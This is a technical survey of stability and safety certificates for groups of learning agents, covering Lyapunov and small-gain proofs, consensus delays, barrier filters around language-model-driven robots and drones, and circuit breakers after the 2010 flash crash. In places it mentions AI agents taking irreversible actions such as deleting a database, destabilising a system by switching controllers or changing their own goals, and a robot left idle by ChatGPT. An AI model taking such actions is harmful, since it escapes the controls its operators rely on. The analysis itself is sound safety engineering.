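Czechowski and Oliehoek argue that trapping regions have an important advantage over Lyapunov methods, which work only where learning converges, at least locally. That limit applies to the usual Lyapunov function, which falls along every trajectory until the system settles. But a quantity that falls only outside a certain region can prove that trajectories end up in or near that region, whatever they do inside it.

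The best-known example is the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable model of atmospheric convection. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Compute Trapping Regions for Lossless Quadratic Systems* (Liao, Heide and colleagues, 2024) uses the squared distance from the point $(0, 0, 38)$ as an energy. This energy falls everywhere outside a ball of radius 39.25, so every trajectory eventually enters the ball and stays there, even though the system has no stable fixed point. An earlier formula gave a radius of 101.33. *Trapping Regions for Quadratic Systems with Generalized Lossless Nonlinearities* (Bhattacharjee, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses ellipsoids instead of balls for a similar system with four variables. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that trajectories end up within 50.94 of the origin, while 1,000 simulations gave a figure of 42.34. The proven bound is 20 per cent larger, a fairly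 small difference given that it covers every starting point.

An energy function also works for the two learners above, which Czechowski and Oliehoek present as a case where no Lyapunov function can exist. In continuous time, $\psi^2 + \theta^2$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}(\psi^2 + \theta^2) = -8(\psi^4 + \theta^4),$$

so it is an ordinary Lyapunov function, and the learners settle at zero. In discrete time they overshoot slightly and end up cycling around zero instead, so there is no Lyapunov function that proves convergence. However, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.0046$, $\psi^2 + \theta^2$ still falls at every step that starts in the square but more than 0.0004 from zero. The energy function therefore proves that the learners end up within about 0.0004 of equilibrium, while the square only proves that neither variable ever exceeds 0.1.

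Energy functions can also take much less computation to check. Liao and colleagues tested systems with up to 669 variables, and the computing time grew with about the fourth power of the number of variables. Their method works only when the quadratic terms neither add nor remove energy. The replicator equation for two players has cubic terms, so the method does not apply to it directly. Boxes do not have this restriction, and their limits are easier to match to practical requirements such as a minimum green time.

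### Noise and new agents

The definition of a trapping region assumes that agents follow $F$ exactly, but real learners respond to noisy rewards. If noise never changes any $F_i$ by more than some amount $n$, agents still cannot leave a box if $F_i$ points inwards by more than $n$ on every face and the learning rate is small enough. For the two learners with $r = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the margin is 0.003, so the proof holds only if $n$ is below 0.003. Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so if it affects every step equally, the learners will eventually leave any box of this kind. An engineer could then prove only that the probability of leaving within a stated period is small.

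In some games, any noise, however weak, makes learners leave a region they would otherwise stay in. In matching pennies, smooth learning without noise keeps each player's probability of choosing heads between fixed limits, such as 0.2 and 0.8. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) proves that with random shocks to payoffs, learners in games like this leave any such range in finite time. They drift towards the edges of the strategy space, where agents play one action almost all the time.

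Agents can stay inside a different kind of region even when their learning is noisy. Suppose players of rock-paper-scissors can also forfeit a round, which always scores −2, while an ordinary loss scores −1. As long as the opponent doesn't forfeit, forfeiting earns less than any of the other three actions. A set of actions is *closed under better replies* if every agent does worse by going outside the set while the others stay in it, as is true of rock, paper and scissors here. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023) showed in *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* that, for a broad class of noisy learning rules, the mixtures of a set of actions are stable and attracting exactly when the set is closed under better replies. Players who rarely forfeit at the start will therefore very probably stop forfeiting, even if they never settle on how often to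 play rock.

This is useful for assurance because an engineer can check it from the payoffs alone, without knowing which rule in the class each agent uses. But the guarantee holds with a probability below 1, and only if the agents start close enough to the set. It also covers only regions that exclude certain actions entirely, so it could not show that a junction's green time stays above 20 seconds.

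Changes in membership can also invalidate a proof. If each of the learners above had $k$ partners with the same coupling, the condition would become $k\varepsilon < 4r^2$. With $r = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the condition holds for up to three partners but fails with four. An operator who expects the group to grow therefore has to leave enough margin from the start.

Replacing an agent is easier, because the inequalities for each agent must already hold wherever the others are within their limits. If a company swaps one agent for a different algorithm, the proof for the others still holds as long as the new agent influences them in the same way and stays within the old limits. This would fit Czechowski and Oliehoek's proposal that a road authority approve learning algorithms before deployment, because each supplier could be responsible for its own inequalities.

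### Following the learning process step by step

A trapping region bounds the system's state for an unlimited number of steps. Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed number, by calculating a set that contains every state the system could reach within those steps. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) does this for a neural network's parameters during training, for example when an attacker may have altered some of the data. It keeps a lower and an upper bound for each parameter and updates them at every training step. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) explains the underlying technique, in which each calculation in the network uses intervals instead of single numbers.

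The method usually less than doubles training time, but its bounds can be very loose. For example, the rule $x \to x - 0.1x$ shrinks $x$ by a tenth, so values between $-1$ and $1$ move to between $-0.9$ and $0.9$. Simple interval arithmetic gives a range of $-1.1$ to $1.1$ instead, because it treats the two occurrences of $x$ as unrelated. After 50 steps, the calculated range is about $-117$ to $117$, while the true range is about $-0.005$ to $0.005$. The boundary check avoids this problem because at $x = 1$ the change is exactly $-0.1$, which points inwards.

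Real training runs have similar difficulties. *Abstract Gradient Training* reports that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data. Tighter bounds take more computation. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that computing exact gradient bounds is NP-hard in general, so a fast method that always works probably doesn't exist.

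These analyses cover one network at a time. With several learners, each one's training data depends on what the others do, and the bounds would have to allow for every combination of their possible parameters. The bounds would probably become useless even sooner than they do for a single network.

Other tools check agents after training rather than during it. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) tests whether trained agents meet complex requirements in turn-based games. The Verse library (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calculates which states agents can reach when they follow decision rules written in Python and move according to a black-box simulator. These results would no longer apply if the agents started learning again.

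### Choosing a region that means safety

Even a correct proof is useful only to the extent that staying inside the region matters. In the traffic example, it matters because a minimum green time keeps vehicles and pedestrians from waiting indefinitely. Czechowski and Oliehoek verified a region for two competing companies that learn how much to produce. One company's output stays between 0.15 and 0.3 and the other's between 0.1 and 0.3, so neither stops producing.

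But a programmer could enforce these limits directly, for instance by blocking any green time below 20 seconds in the junction software. A trapping region is more valuable when whoever needs the guarantee cannot change the agents' software. It also shows that the agents will not keep trying to cross the limit, whereas a hard limit in the software would hide such attempts.

Many hazards depend on what several agents do together, and separate limits for each agent may not rule them out. In the earlier example, the hazard was all three backup jobs using the same server. If each job independently chooses the first server with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, all three can still use the same server up to 52 per cent of the time. A region with a different shape could exclude the combinations of probabilities that make this likely, but it would be harder to verify than a box.

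Limits on a neural network's weights rarely have an obvious effect on its behaviour, so it often makes more sense to define safety by what happens in the environment, such as the distance between two vehicles. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) does this by looking for a set of environment states that the agents' joint policy can keep the system inside forever. In environments with chance events, every possible outcome has to stay in the set.

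*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) restricts a learner to a family of controllers that all keep a physical system inside the same safe set. The learner can then cycle or wander among these controllers without making the system unsafe. Engineers don't need to predict which controllers the learner will choose, but they do need a good model of the physical system. They also use barrier functions to keep physical agents inside safe sets (see the next section).

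## Stability certificates for coupled agents

Engineers who connect generators, aircraft or robots rarely analyse the whole system at once. They prove properties of each part and then of the connections between them. The second step is essential because connecting stable parts can produce an unstable system.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two agents' deviations from normal, for example how far two trading programs' bids are above their usual level. On its own, each agent returns to normal at rate 1, but each also reacts to the other's deviation with strength $\gamma$:

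$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + \gamma x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2 + \gamma x_1 .$$

Adding and subtracting the equations shows that the sum of the deviations changes exponentially at rate $-1+\gamma$ and their difference at rate $-1-\gamma$. Once $\gamma$ exceeds 1, the sum grows without limit, even though each agent would pass any test run on it alone.

If ten agents all influence each other in this way, the sum changes at rate $-1+9\gamma$, so the group is stable only if $\gamma < 1/9$. With $\gamma = 0.2$, a pair recovers from disturbances at rate 0.8, while a group of ten diverges at rate 0.8. Testing every pair would therefore not reveal the instability.

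### Lyapunov functions and loop gain

A *certificate* is a proof of stability in a form that other people can check. The classic kind is a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the fixed point, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. For the two agents, $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ works:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -2x_1^2 - 2x_2^2 + 4\gamma x_1 x_2 \le -2(1-\gamma)V,$$

because $2x_1x_2$ is never more than $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, $V$ shrinks at least exponentially.

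Checking a Lyapunov function is usually much easier than finding one. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses language models to propose functions, which a solver or the proof checker Lean then verifies. A wrong proposal wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

A system can be stable even if we haven't found a function that proves it. Suppose the first agent reacts to the second with strength 3, and the second reacts to the first with strength 0.2. When both deviations are 1, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is rising, so this function can't prove stability. But the system is stable, and we can prove this with $x_1^2 + 15x_2^2$.

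The *small-gain condition* gives the same answer without a search. In the long run, the first deviation is at most 3 times the largest value of the second, and the second is at most 0.2 times the largest value of the first. Each trip round the loop multiplies any bound by $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$, so the bounds shrink to zero. The system is stable if this product, the loop gain, is below 1. The booksellers' loop gain was about 1.27, which does not meet the condition.

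The small-gain condition also has a version for nonlinear agents. *A Lyapunov-Based Small-Gain Theorem for Fixed-Time Stability* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) uses a separate Lyapunov function for each subsystem, and each function allows for outside influence. If the nonlinear condition holds, the whole system settles within a fixed time, wherever it starts.

A larger group is stable if each agent's total incoming coupling is less than the rate at which it recovers on its own. For ten fully connected agents, the condition is $9\gamma < 1$, which is the exact limit. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours, so $\gamma$ only has to be below 1/2, however many agents there are. Hussain and colleagues' condition for learning agents has the same form, with exploration in place of recovery.

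*Cluster-Based Distributed Small-Signal Stability Certificates for Grid-Forming Inverter Networks* (2026) uses a similar ratio of coupling to damping for the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to a power grid. Engineers can also use the largest ratio to identify which inverter to fix first. For large networks, *Small-gain analysis of exponential incremental input/output-to-state stability for large-scale distributed systems* (2026) splits the verification into problems that depend only on the individual subsystems.

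The simple test is stricter than necessary for uneven networks. If nine agents are each linked only to a tenth agent, the test requires $\gamma < 1/9$ because the tenth agent has nine links, but the true limit is 1/3.

### Contraction

A Lyapunov function of this kind requires engineers to know where the system should settle. *Contraction* does not. An update rule $F$ is a contraction if some $q$ below 1 satisfies

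$$\lVert F(x) - F(y) \rVert \le q\, \lVert x - y \rVert$$

for every pair of states. Any two trajectories then approach each other, and the system has exactly one fixed point, which it reaches from every start.

*SDG-MoE* (2026) derives such a condition for a model whose internal components, called experts, adjust their outputs in response to one another. Each round mixes the experts' current state with their original state, which has weight $\beta$. The rounds are certain to converge if $q = (1-\beta)(1+s)$ is below 1, where $s$ measures how sensitive the adjustment is to the current state. With $\beta = 0.2$, this guarantees convergence for $s = 0.2$ ($q = 0.96$) but not for $s = 0.3$ ($q = 1.04$). If experts influence one another more strongly, the original state therefore needs more weight to guarantee convergence. These experts are parts of one network, so the result doesn't cover separate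 agents that exchange text.

Contraction rules out cycles, chaos and multiple attractors, so it is often too strong a requirement. A population that can settle on either of two words has two attractors, so its dynamics can't be contracting, even if both words are harmless.

The bounds can also be extremely loose. *Stochastic Stability of Nonlinear MPPI via Contraction Theory and Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) certifies a bound of about 100 for a controller whose measured average settled between 0.2 and 0.4, even though the configuration had an unusually large stability margin. Such a bound is correct but nearly useless to an engineer who needs the value to stay below 1.

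### Agreement over a slow network

Robots that need a common heading or meeting point often use a *consensus protocol*, in which each agent moves towards its neighbours:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_{j \text{ linked to } i} (x_j - x_i), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = -Lx .$$

The network's *Laplacian* matrix, $L$, has each agent's number of neighbours on the diagonal and $-1$ for each link. Its smallest eigenvalue is zero, because agents that already agree do not move. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) gives the standard result that the second-smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, sets how fast the agents reach agreement.

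Without delays, this protocol always works on a connected network. Now suppose every agent acts on differences that are $\tau$ out of date. A disagreement $z$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ then follows

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\lambda\, z(t-\tau).$$

When $\lambda\tau = \pi/2$, the disagreement oscillates forever, because each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. Longer delays make it grow. The largest eigenvalue reaches this point first, which gives the limit that the control theorists Reza Olfati-Saber and Richard Murray derived:

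$$\tau < \frac{\pi}{2\lambda_{\max}} .$$

The table shows what this means for three networks. The halving times are for the slowest-fading disagreement when there is no delay.

| Network | Agents | Time to halve disagreement | Delay limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked | 10 | 0.069 | 0.157 |
| Everyone linked | 100 | 0.0069 | 0.0157 |
| Ring | 10 | 1.8 | 0.39 |
| Ring | 100 | 176 | 0.39 |
| Star | 10 | 0.69 | 0.157 |
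| Star | 100 | 0.69 | 0.0157 |

In a fully linked group of $n$ agents, every eigenvalue except the zero one equals $n$, so the delay limit is $\pi/(2n)$. Adding agents makes agreement faster but leaves less room for delay. If the unit of time is a minute, ten agents can tolerate a delay of 9.4 seconds and a hundred agents less than one second. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) reports a median of 2.0 seconds for one call to a language model in a simulation of drones, which would exceed the limit for a hundred agents.

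One simple remedy is for each agent to move towards the group's average instead of adding up all the differences. The delay limit is then $\pi/2$ for any number of agents, and disagreement halves every 0.69 time units. A second remedy is for agents to compare old messages with their own current position instead of their old one. On a connected network with two-way links, they then agree for any fixed delay, though possibly on a different value. The delay limit therefore depends on a programming detail that a diagram of the network would not show.

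### Certificates for AI agents

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) applies these tools to a single AI agent in charge of a physical system. Depending on its authority, the agent may adjust the controller's parameters, switch between controllers, rearrange its own workflow or change its goals. These changes can be harmful in combination even when each is safe alone.

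Suppose a Lyapunov function $V$ falls at rate $r$ while one controller is running, but each switch can multiply it by up to $\nu$. The system is stable if the average time between switches satisfies

$$T > \frac{\ln \nu}{r - c},$$

where $c$ is the part of the decay rate lost to delay or to changes in the controller's parameters. With $r = 1$ per second and $\nu = 2$, switches must be at least 0.69 seconds apart on average. If delays use up 0.6 of the decay rate, the minimum becomes 1.73 seconds. An agent that always picks whichever controller looks best at the moment can therefore destabilise a system that would be stable under any one of them. In a simulation with two stable controllers and no delay, the formula required 1.30 seconds between switches, and the system became unstable below about 1.2.

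Eslami and Yu describe the decay rate as a *stability budget* that delay, adaptation and switching all use up. This framing is useful, but their most general theorem has a flaw as stated. It requires $V$ to be at least a positive constant times the squared size of the whole state, including the agent's parameters and goals, and to decay exponentially while those parameters and goals are held fixed. Both conditions can hold only if the parameters and goals are fixed at zero, since otherwise their size keeps $V$ above a positive value. Letting $V$ measure only the physical system and the agent's memory could repair the theorem. The simpler results for switching do not have this problem.

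If one agent controls the adaptation rate, another the switching and a third the delays, no agent can check or enforce the budget alone. Eslami and Yu suggest a shared budget or a supervisor, but leave the analysis to future work. They acknowledge that the necessary bounds may be hard to establish for language models.

Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, does analyse a group. The setting is a bank or similar institution whose $K$ generative models keep adapting and influence one another, perhaps through shared training data. The state $W^k$ of model $k$ is meant to be a small summary, such as the weights of an add-on module, since the equations are not credible for billions of raw weights. Apart from noise, it follows

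$$\frac{dW^k}{dt} = -\alpha W^k + \gamma \sum_j A_{kj}(\Phi - W^j),$$

where $\Phi$ is a shared target and the influences $A_{kj}$ on each model add up to 1. The group is stable if

$$\gamma < \frac{\alpha}{|\lambda_{\min}(A)|},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(A)$ is the most negative eigenvalue of the matrix of influences. The certificate itself uses a simple sum of squares as its Lyapunov function and sometimes gives a lower limit. For five models and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limits are:

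| Network | Exact limit on $\gamma$ | Limit found in simulation | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked | 0.400 | 0.404 | 0.400 |
| Ring | 0.124 | 0.120 | 0.124 |
| Star | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.080 |

The star has a lower certified limit because its models influence each other unequally. The central model fully determines the input to each outer model, but each outer model supplies only a quarter of the central model's input. As with the pair that had strengths of 3 and 0.2, an unweighted sum of squares rises in some states even though the system is stable. The gap between the certified and actual limits widens as the star grows, and for a star of 100 models the certificate covers only about a fifth of the stable range. This error is safe because it only excludes stable systems, and Nagaraj notes that a weighted function could close the gap.

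The finding that fully linked groups are the safest depends on the sign of the coupling. In Nagaraj's equation, when one model is above the target, the others move down. Ten fully linked models that compensate for each other like this stay stable up to $\gamma = 9\alpha$. If the models copied each other's deviations instead, as in the opening example, the limit would be $\alpha$ for all three networks.

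Nagaraj describes the coupling as a pull towards a weighted average of the target and the other models. A true pull of that kind could not destabilise these models, because it would work like the consensus protocol. An engineer therefore has to find out whether the models copy, compensate for or approach one another before using the formula.

The certificate depends only on declared values of $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $A$. Nagaraj proposes a cryptographic proof that lets a firm show its declared values satisfy the condition without revealing $A$. The proof verifies the arithmetic, but the declared values may still describe the models badly. The firm has to repeat the proof whenever the configuration changes.

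Nagaraj rejects checking the Lyapunov inequality against the models' live weights every day, because the inequality becomes easier to satisfy as the weights grow. A system that had already blown up would therefore pass most easily. The suggested monitoring routine still includes this daily check.

One simulation shows how separate checks can miss a shared problem. Ten uncoupled models all drift slightly in the same direction. None exceeds its own alarm level of twice the normal value, but their total exceeds the joint alarm level of 1.5 times normal. Much of this effect comes from the choice of alarm levels, since nine of the ten models would also have exceeded an individual level of 1.5 times normal. Still, averaging over ten models reduces noise, which is a good reason to set the joint level lower.

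All these simulations use the same linear equations as the theory, so they confirm the algebra but do not show that real models behave this way. *Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis* (2026) has a similar limitation. It tests its certificates on a simplified model of debate, in which agents move towards a mixture of the messages they see and give more weight to those they already agree with. A group in this model cannot become more confident than its most confident member, whereas the Llama agents in an earlier section did.

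### Filters around the model

Du and Chan reviewed language models in control systems and found almost no stability proofs that include the model. In most of the systems they recommend, the language model sets targets every few seconds or minutes, while a fast conventional controller does the rest. They propose treating the model's mistakes as a disturbance. If the controller is *input-to-state stable*, the system's deviation eventually stays within a bound that depends on the largest disturbance. For example, if $dx/dt = -x + d$ and $|d|$ is never more than 0.1, $x$ ends up within 0.1 of zero.

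This approach needs a bound on the model's mistakes, and no one has a general one. Even a probabilistic bound becomes less likely to hold on every call as the number of calls grows. If each call has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the bound, at least one of 1,000 independent calls will almost certainly exceed it.

Engineers can instead put a filter between the model and the machinery to change the model's proposed actions when necessary. Du and Chan consider this the only approach that offers a real safety guarantee for groups of agents today.

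Many filters use a *barrier function* $h$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -c\,h$$

for some positive constant $c$. The system may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one nearest to the original. A trapping region describes states that agents already stay inside, whereas a barrier filter changes their commands to keep them there.

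*CoPlanVLM* (2026) uses such a filter for two robots that follow paths planned by a vision-language model. For each hazard, $h = d^2 - R^2$, where $d$ is the distance to the hazard and $R$ is the safety radius. With $R = 1$ metre and $c = 1$ per second, a robot 2 metres from a fixed obstacle may approach it at up to 0.75 metres per second. At 1.1 metres the limit is about 0.1 metres per second, and at 1 metre it is zero.

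The filter works regardless of how the controller produced the command. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) emphasises that safety filters are independent of the controller they check. A developer can replace the language model without redoing the proof, as long as the robots and the filter stay the same.

*SwarmGPT* (Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues, 2024) is a system of this kind for drone shows. GPT-4 receives the beat, loudness and chords of a song and designs a choreography, either as a list of positions or from a library of 12 movements such as spirals and waves. The filter then calculates a smooth path for each drone that stays close to the design. It enforces limits on speed and thrust, keeps the drones inside the arena, and surrounds each drone with an ellipsoid that others may not enter, partly because each drone pushes air downwards. The filter recalculates each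 drone's path eight times a second, using the paths planned by neighbouring drones in the previous round.

The filter corrected unsafe designs in simulations of up to 200 drones, and up to 20 real drones flew the corrected designs. With 20 drones, the filter moved them by an average of 8.5 centimetres when GPT-4 used the library and 23 centimetres when GPT-4 chose positions directly.

If the calculation succeeds, each new path satisfies the limits at the sampled moments and keeps clear of the neighbours' previous paths. This does not guarantee permanent separation, because the neighbours may change their paths in the same round and Schuck and colleagues do not prove that a solution will always exist in the next one. They acknowledge that impossible designs may prevent the filter from converging. For the real flights, they calculated all the paths in advance, so any failure in the calculation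 would have happened before take-off. The ellipsoids also have to allow for tracking error, because the drones strayed from their paths by about 5 centimetres on average.

Du and Chan also list the drone simulator *SkySim* (Shibu, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) as an example of a certified filter, but it has no proof of safety. Its drones are attracted to their target positions and repelled by any drone within 0.8 metres. None collided in simulations of up to 30 drones, although they did come closer than 0.8 metres. The repulsion from one neighbour is never more than 1.6 metres per second, while the attraction grows with distance from the target. A drone more than 1.6 metres from its target will therefore keep flying towards another drone directly in its way, and the equations do not guarantee that the other drone will move aside in time.

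Even a sound filter covers only the hazard it was designed for. Ullah and colleagues simulated teams of four drones defending an area against intruders. Every team used the same barrier filter to prevent collisions. The filter was switched off only between a defender and the intruder it was chasing. Intruders got through in 15 per cent of runs against a team that divided up tasks by auction and in 32 per cent against a team with a single commander. The filter used every drone's true position, which real drones would have to estimate. It also guaranteed separation only one step ahead, and only when some command satisfied all the constraints at once, which may not be possible in a crowded space.

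Software agents are harder to filter because tool calls have no equations of motion. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses ordinary logs of states, actions and outcomes instead. It bounds the probability that an agent triggers an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, before its task ends. The paper tests one filter, built from a scripted agent's logs, with that agent and with three language models. In a group, though, the other agents are part of the environment that the logs describe, so replacing one could invalidate the certificate.

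A filter can also keep a system safe by letting it do nothing. *AI Harness* (2026) notes that software controlling an agent's tools may remain safe by stalling, so safety and progress need separate guarantees. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) reports no collisions for a small robot controlled by ChatGPT, but the prompt had to specify a minimum speed to keep ChatGPT from setting it to zero.

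### Checking the assumptions

Small-gain and contraction proofs require a limit on how much an agent's output can change when its input changes. A language model's text has no such limit, because when two candidate words are almost equally likely, a small change in the input can switch which one is chosen and reverse a committee's decision. Experiments give only a lower bound on the maximum sensitivity, since untested inputs could produce larger changes.

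Developers can do better when agents choose between a few fixed answers and only average behaviour matters. In the conformity experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, $\beta$ is the loop gain at the steepest point of the agents' response. A group with $\beta = 2$ fails the small-gain test, which fits the finding that such groups can have two stable majorities.

If agents exchange numbers, software can also reduce the gain by averaging each number with a fixed reference value before passing it on. Giving the reference a weight of 0.6 would cut a gain of 2 to 0.8, but the group would then respond much less to its members' views.

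Message logs show which agents read which others' messages, but agents may also be coupled through shared files, tools or training data. A developer can measure the strength of a known connection by changing one agent's message and comparing the replies, repeating the test enough times to average out randomness. Nagaraj suggests a related test for models that adapt, in which an examiner shifts their shared target and watches the response. In simulations, the shift was detectable within 13 steps at $\gamma = 0.2$ but not within 2,000 steps at $\gamma = 0.05$. If no response is detected, the coupling may be weak or the monitoring may be broken.

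Fixed membership is the easiest assumption to check, at least when one operator controls the whole group. The software can count the agents and block new ones once the group reaches the certified maximum. In the opening example with $\gamma = 0.1$, ten agents recover from disturbances, but an eleventh would put the group exactly at its stability limit, where a shared deviation never fades. The operator also has to fix each model's version, because a provider's update can change an agent's behaviour without changing the count. In an open market, no single operator can limit the number of agents or fix their model versions.

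## Monitoring and interrupting unstable systems in deployment

Even when nobody can prove in advance that a group of agents will stay stable, an operator can monitor the group and intervene when something goes wrong. Stock and futures exchanges have long done this, because the trading programs on them belong to many firms and react to one another within milliseconds. The best-known example of instability in these markets is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and rebounded in little more than half an hour.

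### The flash crash

Staff of the CFTC and the SEC, the US regulators of futures and shares, released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes these findings at length and adds an analysis of trading in the E-mini, the futures contract where the crash began. One E-mini is a bet of about 55,000 dollars on the S&P 500 share index.

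At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts. Each minute, it was set to sell 9 per cent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. Its designers presumably took heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more.

But the program's own sales also added to the trading. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the contracts at first, and such traders usually sell again quickly. Let $B$ be the volume of unrelated trading per minute, and suppose that each contract the program sells leads to $k$ further trades as it passes from hand to hand. The program's sales then follow

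$$s_{t+1} = 0.09\,\big(B + (1+k)\,s_t\big).$$

With $k = 8$ the loop gain is 0.81, and the program ends up selling about five times as fast as it would in response to $B$ alone. If $k$ is above about 10, its sales grow without limit.

This is a simplified model and $k$ is a guess, but the real program sped up by about this much. At the average volume of the previous three days, it would have sold about 530 contracts a minute. It sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute. The market was already nervous that day, so the loop may not explain the whole increase.

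By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent, and buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number they were offering to take at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME Group, which owns the exchange, said that sales of only 1,100 contracts caused the final drop of 12.75 index points, more than 1 per cent, in about half a second.

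In a 2014 draft of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders, whom many people had blamed for the crash, did not cause it but contributed to it by taking the last orders at each price ahead of slower traders. The high-frequency traders they identified, the 16 most active intermediary accounts, together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. During the fall, investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors who were building them up bought, so the high-frequency traders could not have absorbed the difference. Shortly before the fall ended, they made it worse by selling about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, while prices dropped further.

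The relationship between these traders' holdings and prices was about the same during the fall as on the three days before. Much the same trading rule had been fairly harmless when there were plenty of buyers. A monitor that looked for unusual behaviour by the fastest traders might therefore have found nothing, but one that counted the remaining buy orders would have detected the shortage of buyers.

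### What the five-second pause did

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It pauses trading when a chain of *stop orders*, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, would move the price by more than six index points. During the pause traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The software then reopened the market with an auction. Prices stabilised, and by 3:08 they were nearly back to where they had started.

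The pause froze the price while the list of buy orders had time to refill. It did not remove the original cause, because the fund's program had sold less than half of its contracts when the pause began. A pause helps only if something recovers during it. If the two booksellers had stopped their programs for a week, their prices would have resumed climbing from the same point. A pause would not help two language models stuck in a repetitive conversation either, because their transcript does not change while they wait.

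CME Group points out that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause, while share prices, which had no equivalent safeguard, kept falling. The comparison is useful, but it covers only one event and comes from the company that runs the safeguard.

A pause on one exchange can also move the disruption to others. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several companies' shares, but CME Group reports that orders then went to other venues, possibly with fewer buyers, and Accenture shares traded at one cent. Rerouting cannot explain all the price falls, because 3M, another of CME's examples, reached its low a few seconds before the earliest pause CME lists. Across the market, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Later that month, the SEC told Congress that it was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares after large price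 moves.

### When traders see a halt coming

Traders who know the threshold for a halt can act before the market reaches it. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, compared a model market with and without a market-wide halt. In the market with the halt, volatility and trading surged as prices approached the threshold, which made a halt more likely. Researchers call this the *magnet effect*. The paper's data from real markets supported the model.

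Suppose an index moves up or down one point a minute with equal probability, and trading halts when it is five points below its opening level. From three points down, the index has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the halt before it recovers to the opening level. If a rush to sell at three and four points down raises the chance of a further fall there to 70 per cent, the chance of a halt rises to 83 per cent.

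Halting a market can backfire, as it did in China on 4 and 7 January 2016, when market-wide halts ended trading for the day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looks at a small group of shares that hit their own price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull towards those ceilings was six times as strong when the market index came within 3 per cent of the threshold for a general halt.

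These results are consistent with the apparent success in 2010, because traders have little reason to rush to sell before a five-second pause but a strong reason to do so before a halt that lasts until the next day. The trigger may matter too. In the theoretical model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the magnet effect is weaker when the halt depends on volatility instead of the price level.

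Regulators also place duties on the firms that run trading programs. European Union rules that took effect in 2018 require firms to test their algorithms before using them and to check that their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages of the previous six months. Firms must also have a *kill function* that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders. In the United States, a 2010 SEC rule requires brokers with direct access to a market to block orders that exceed preset limits.

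A kill function can stop an instability that tests of a single firm's programs would miss, such as the booksellers' price spiral. But many firms may switch off their programs at the same moment, and if those programs were the main buyers, prices would fall faster.

### Other ways to change the update rule

Price bands suit runaway growth because they limit the price directly, as a 200-dollar ceiling would have done for the book about flies. A badly placed band can hold the price at one of its limits and prevent trade at a price that both sides would accept. Price bands also may not stop oscillations within their limits. In one of the bidding markets described earlier, a minimum bid removed chaos but left the bids alternating between two values.

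Limits on how often agents act give people more time to respond to a fast feedback loop, but don't necessarily change the outcome. With weekly updates, the booksellers would have reached a price of 23 million dollars in ten weeks instead of ten days. Such limits also slow down the agents whose actions stabilise the system, and can leave all agents acting on old information, which makes overshooting worse. In their 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues preferred short pauses to taxes, fees or limits on high-frequency traders, because they thought these traders would pass the costs on to other investors.

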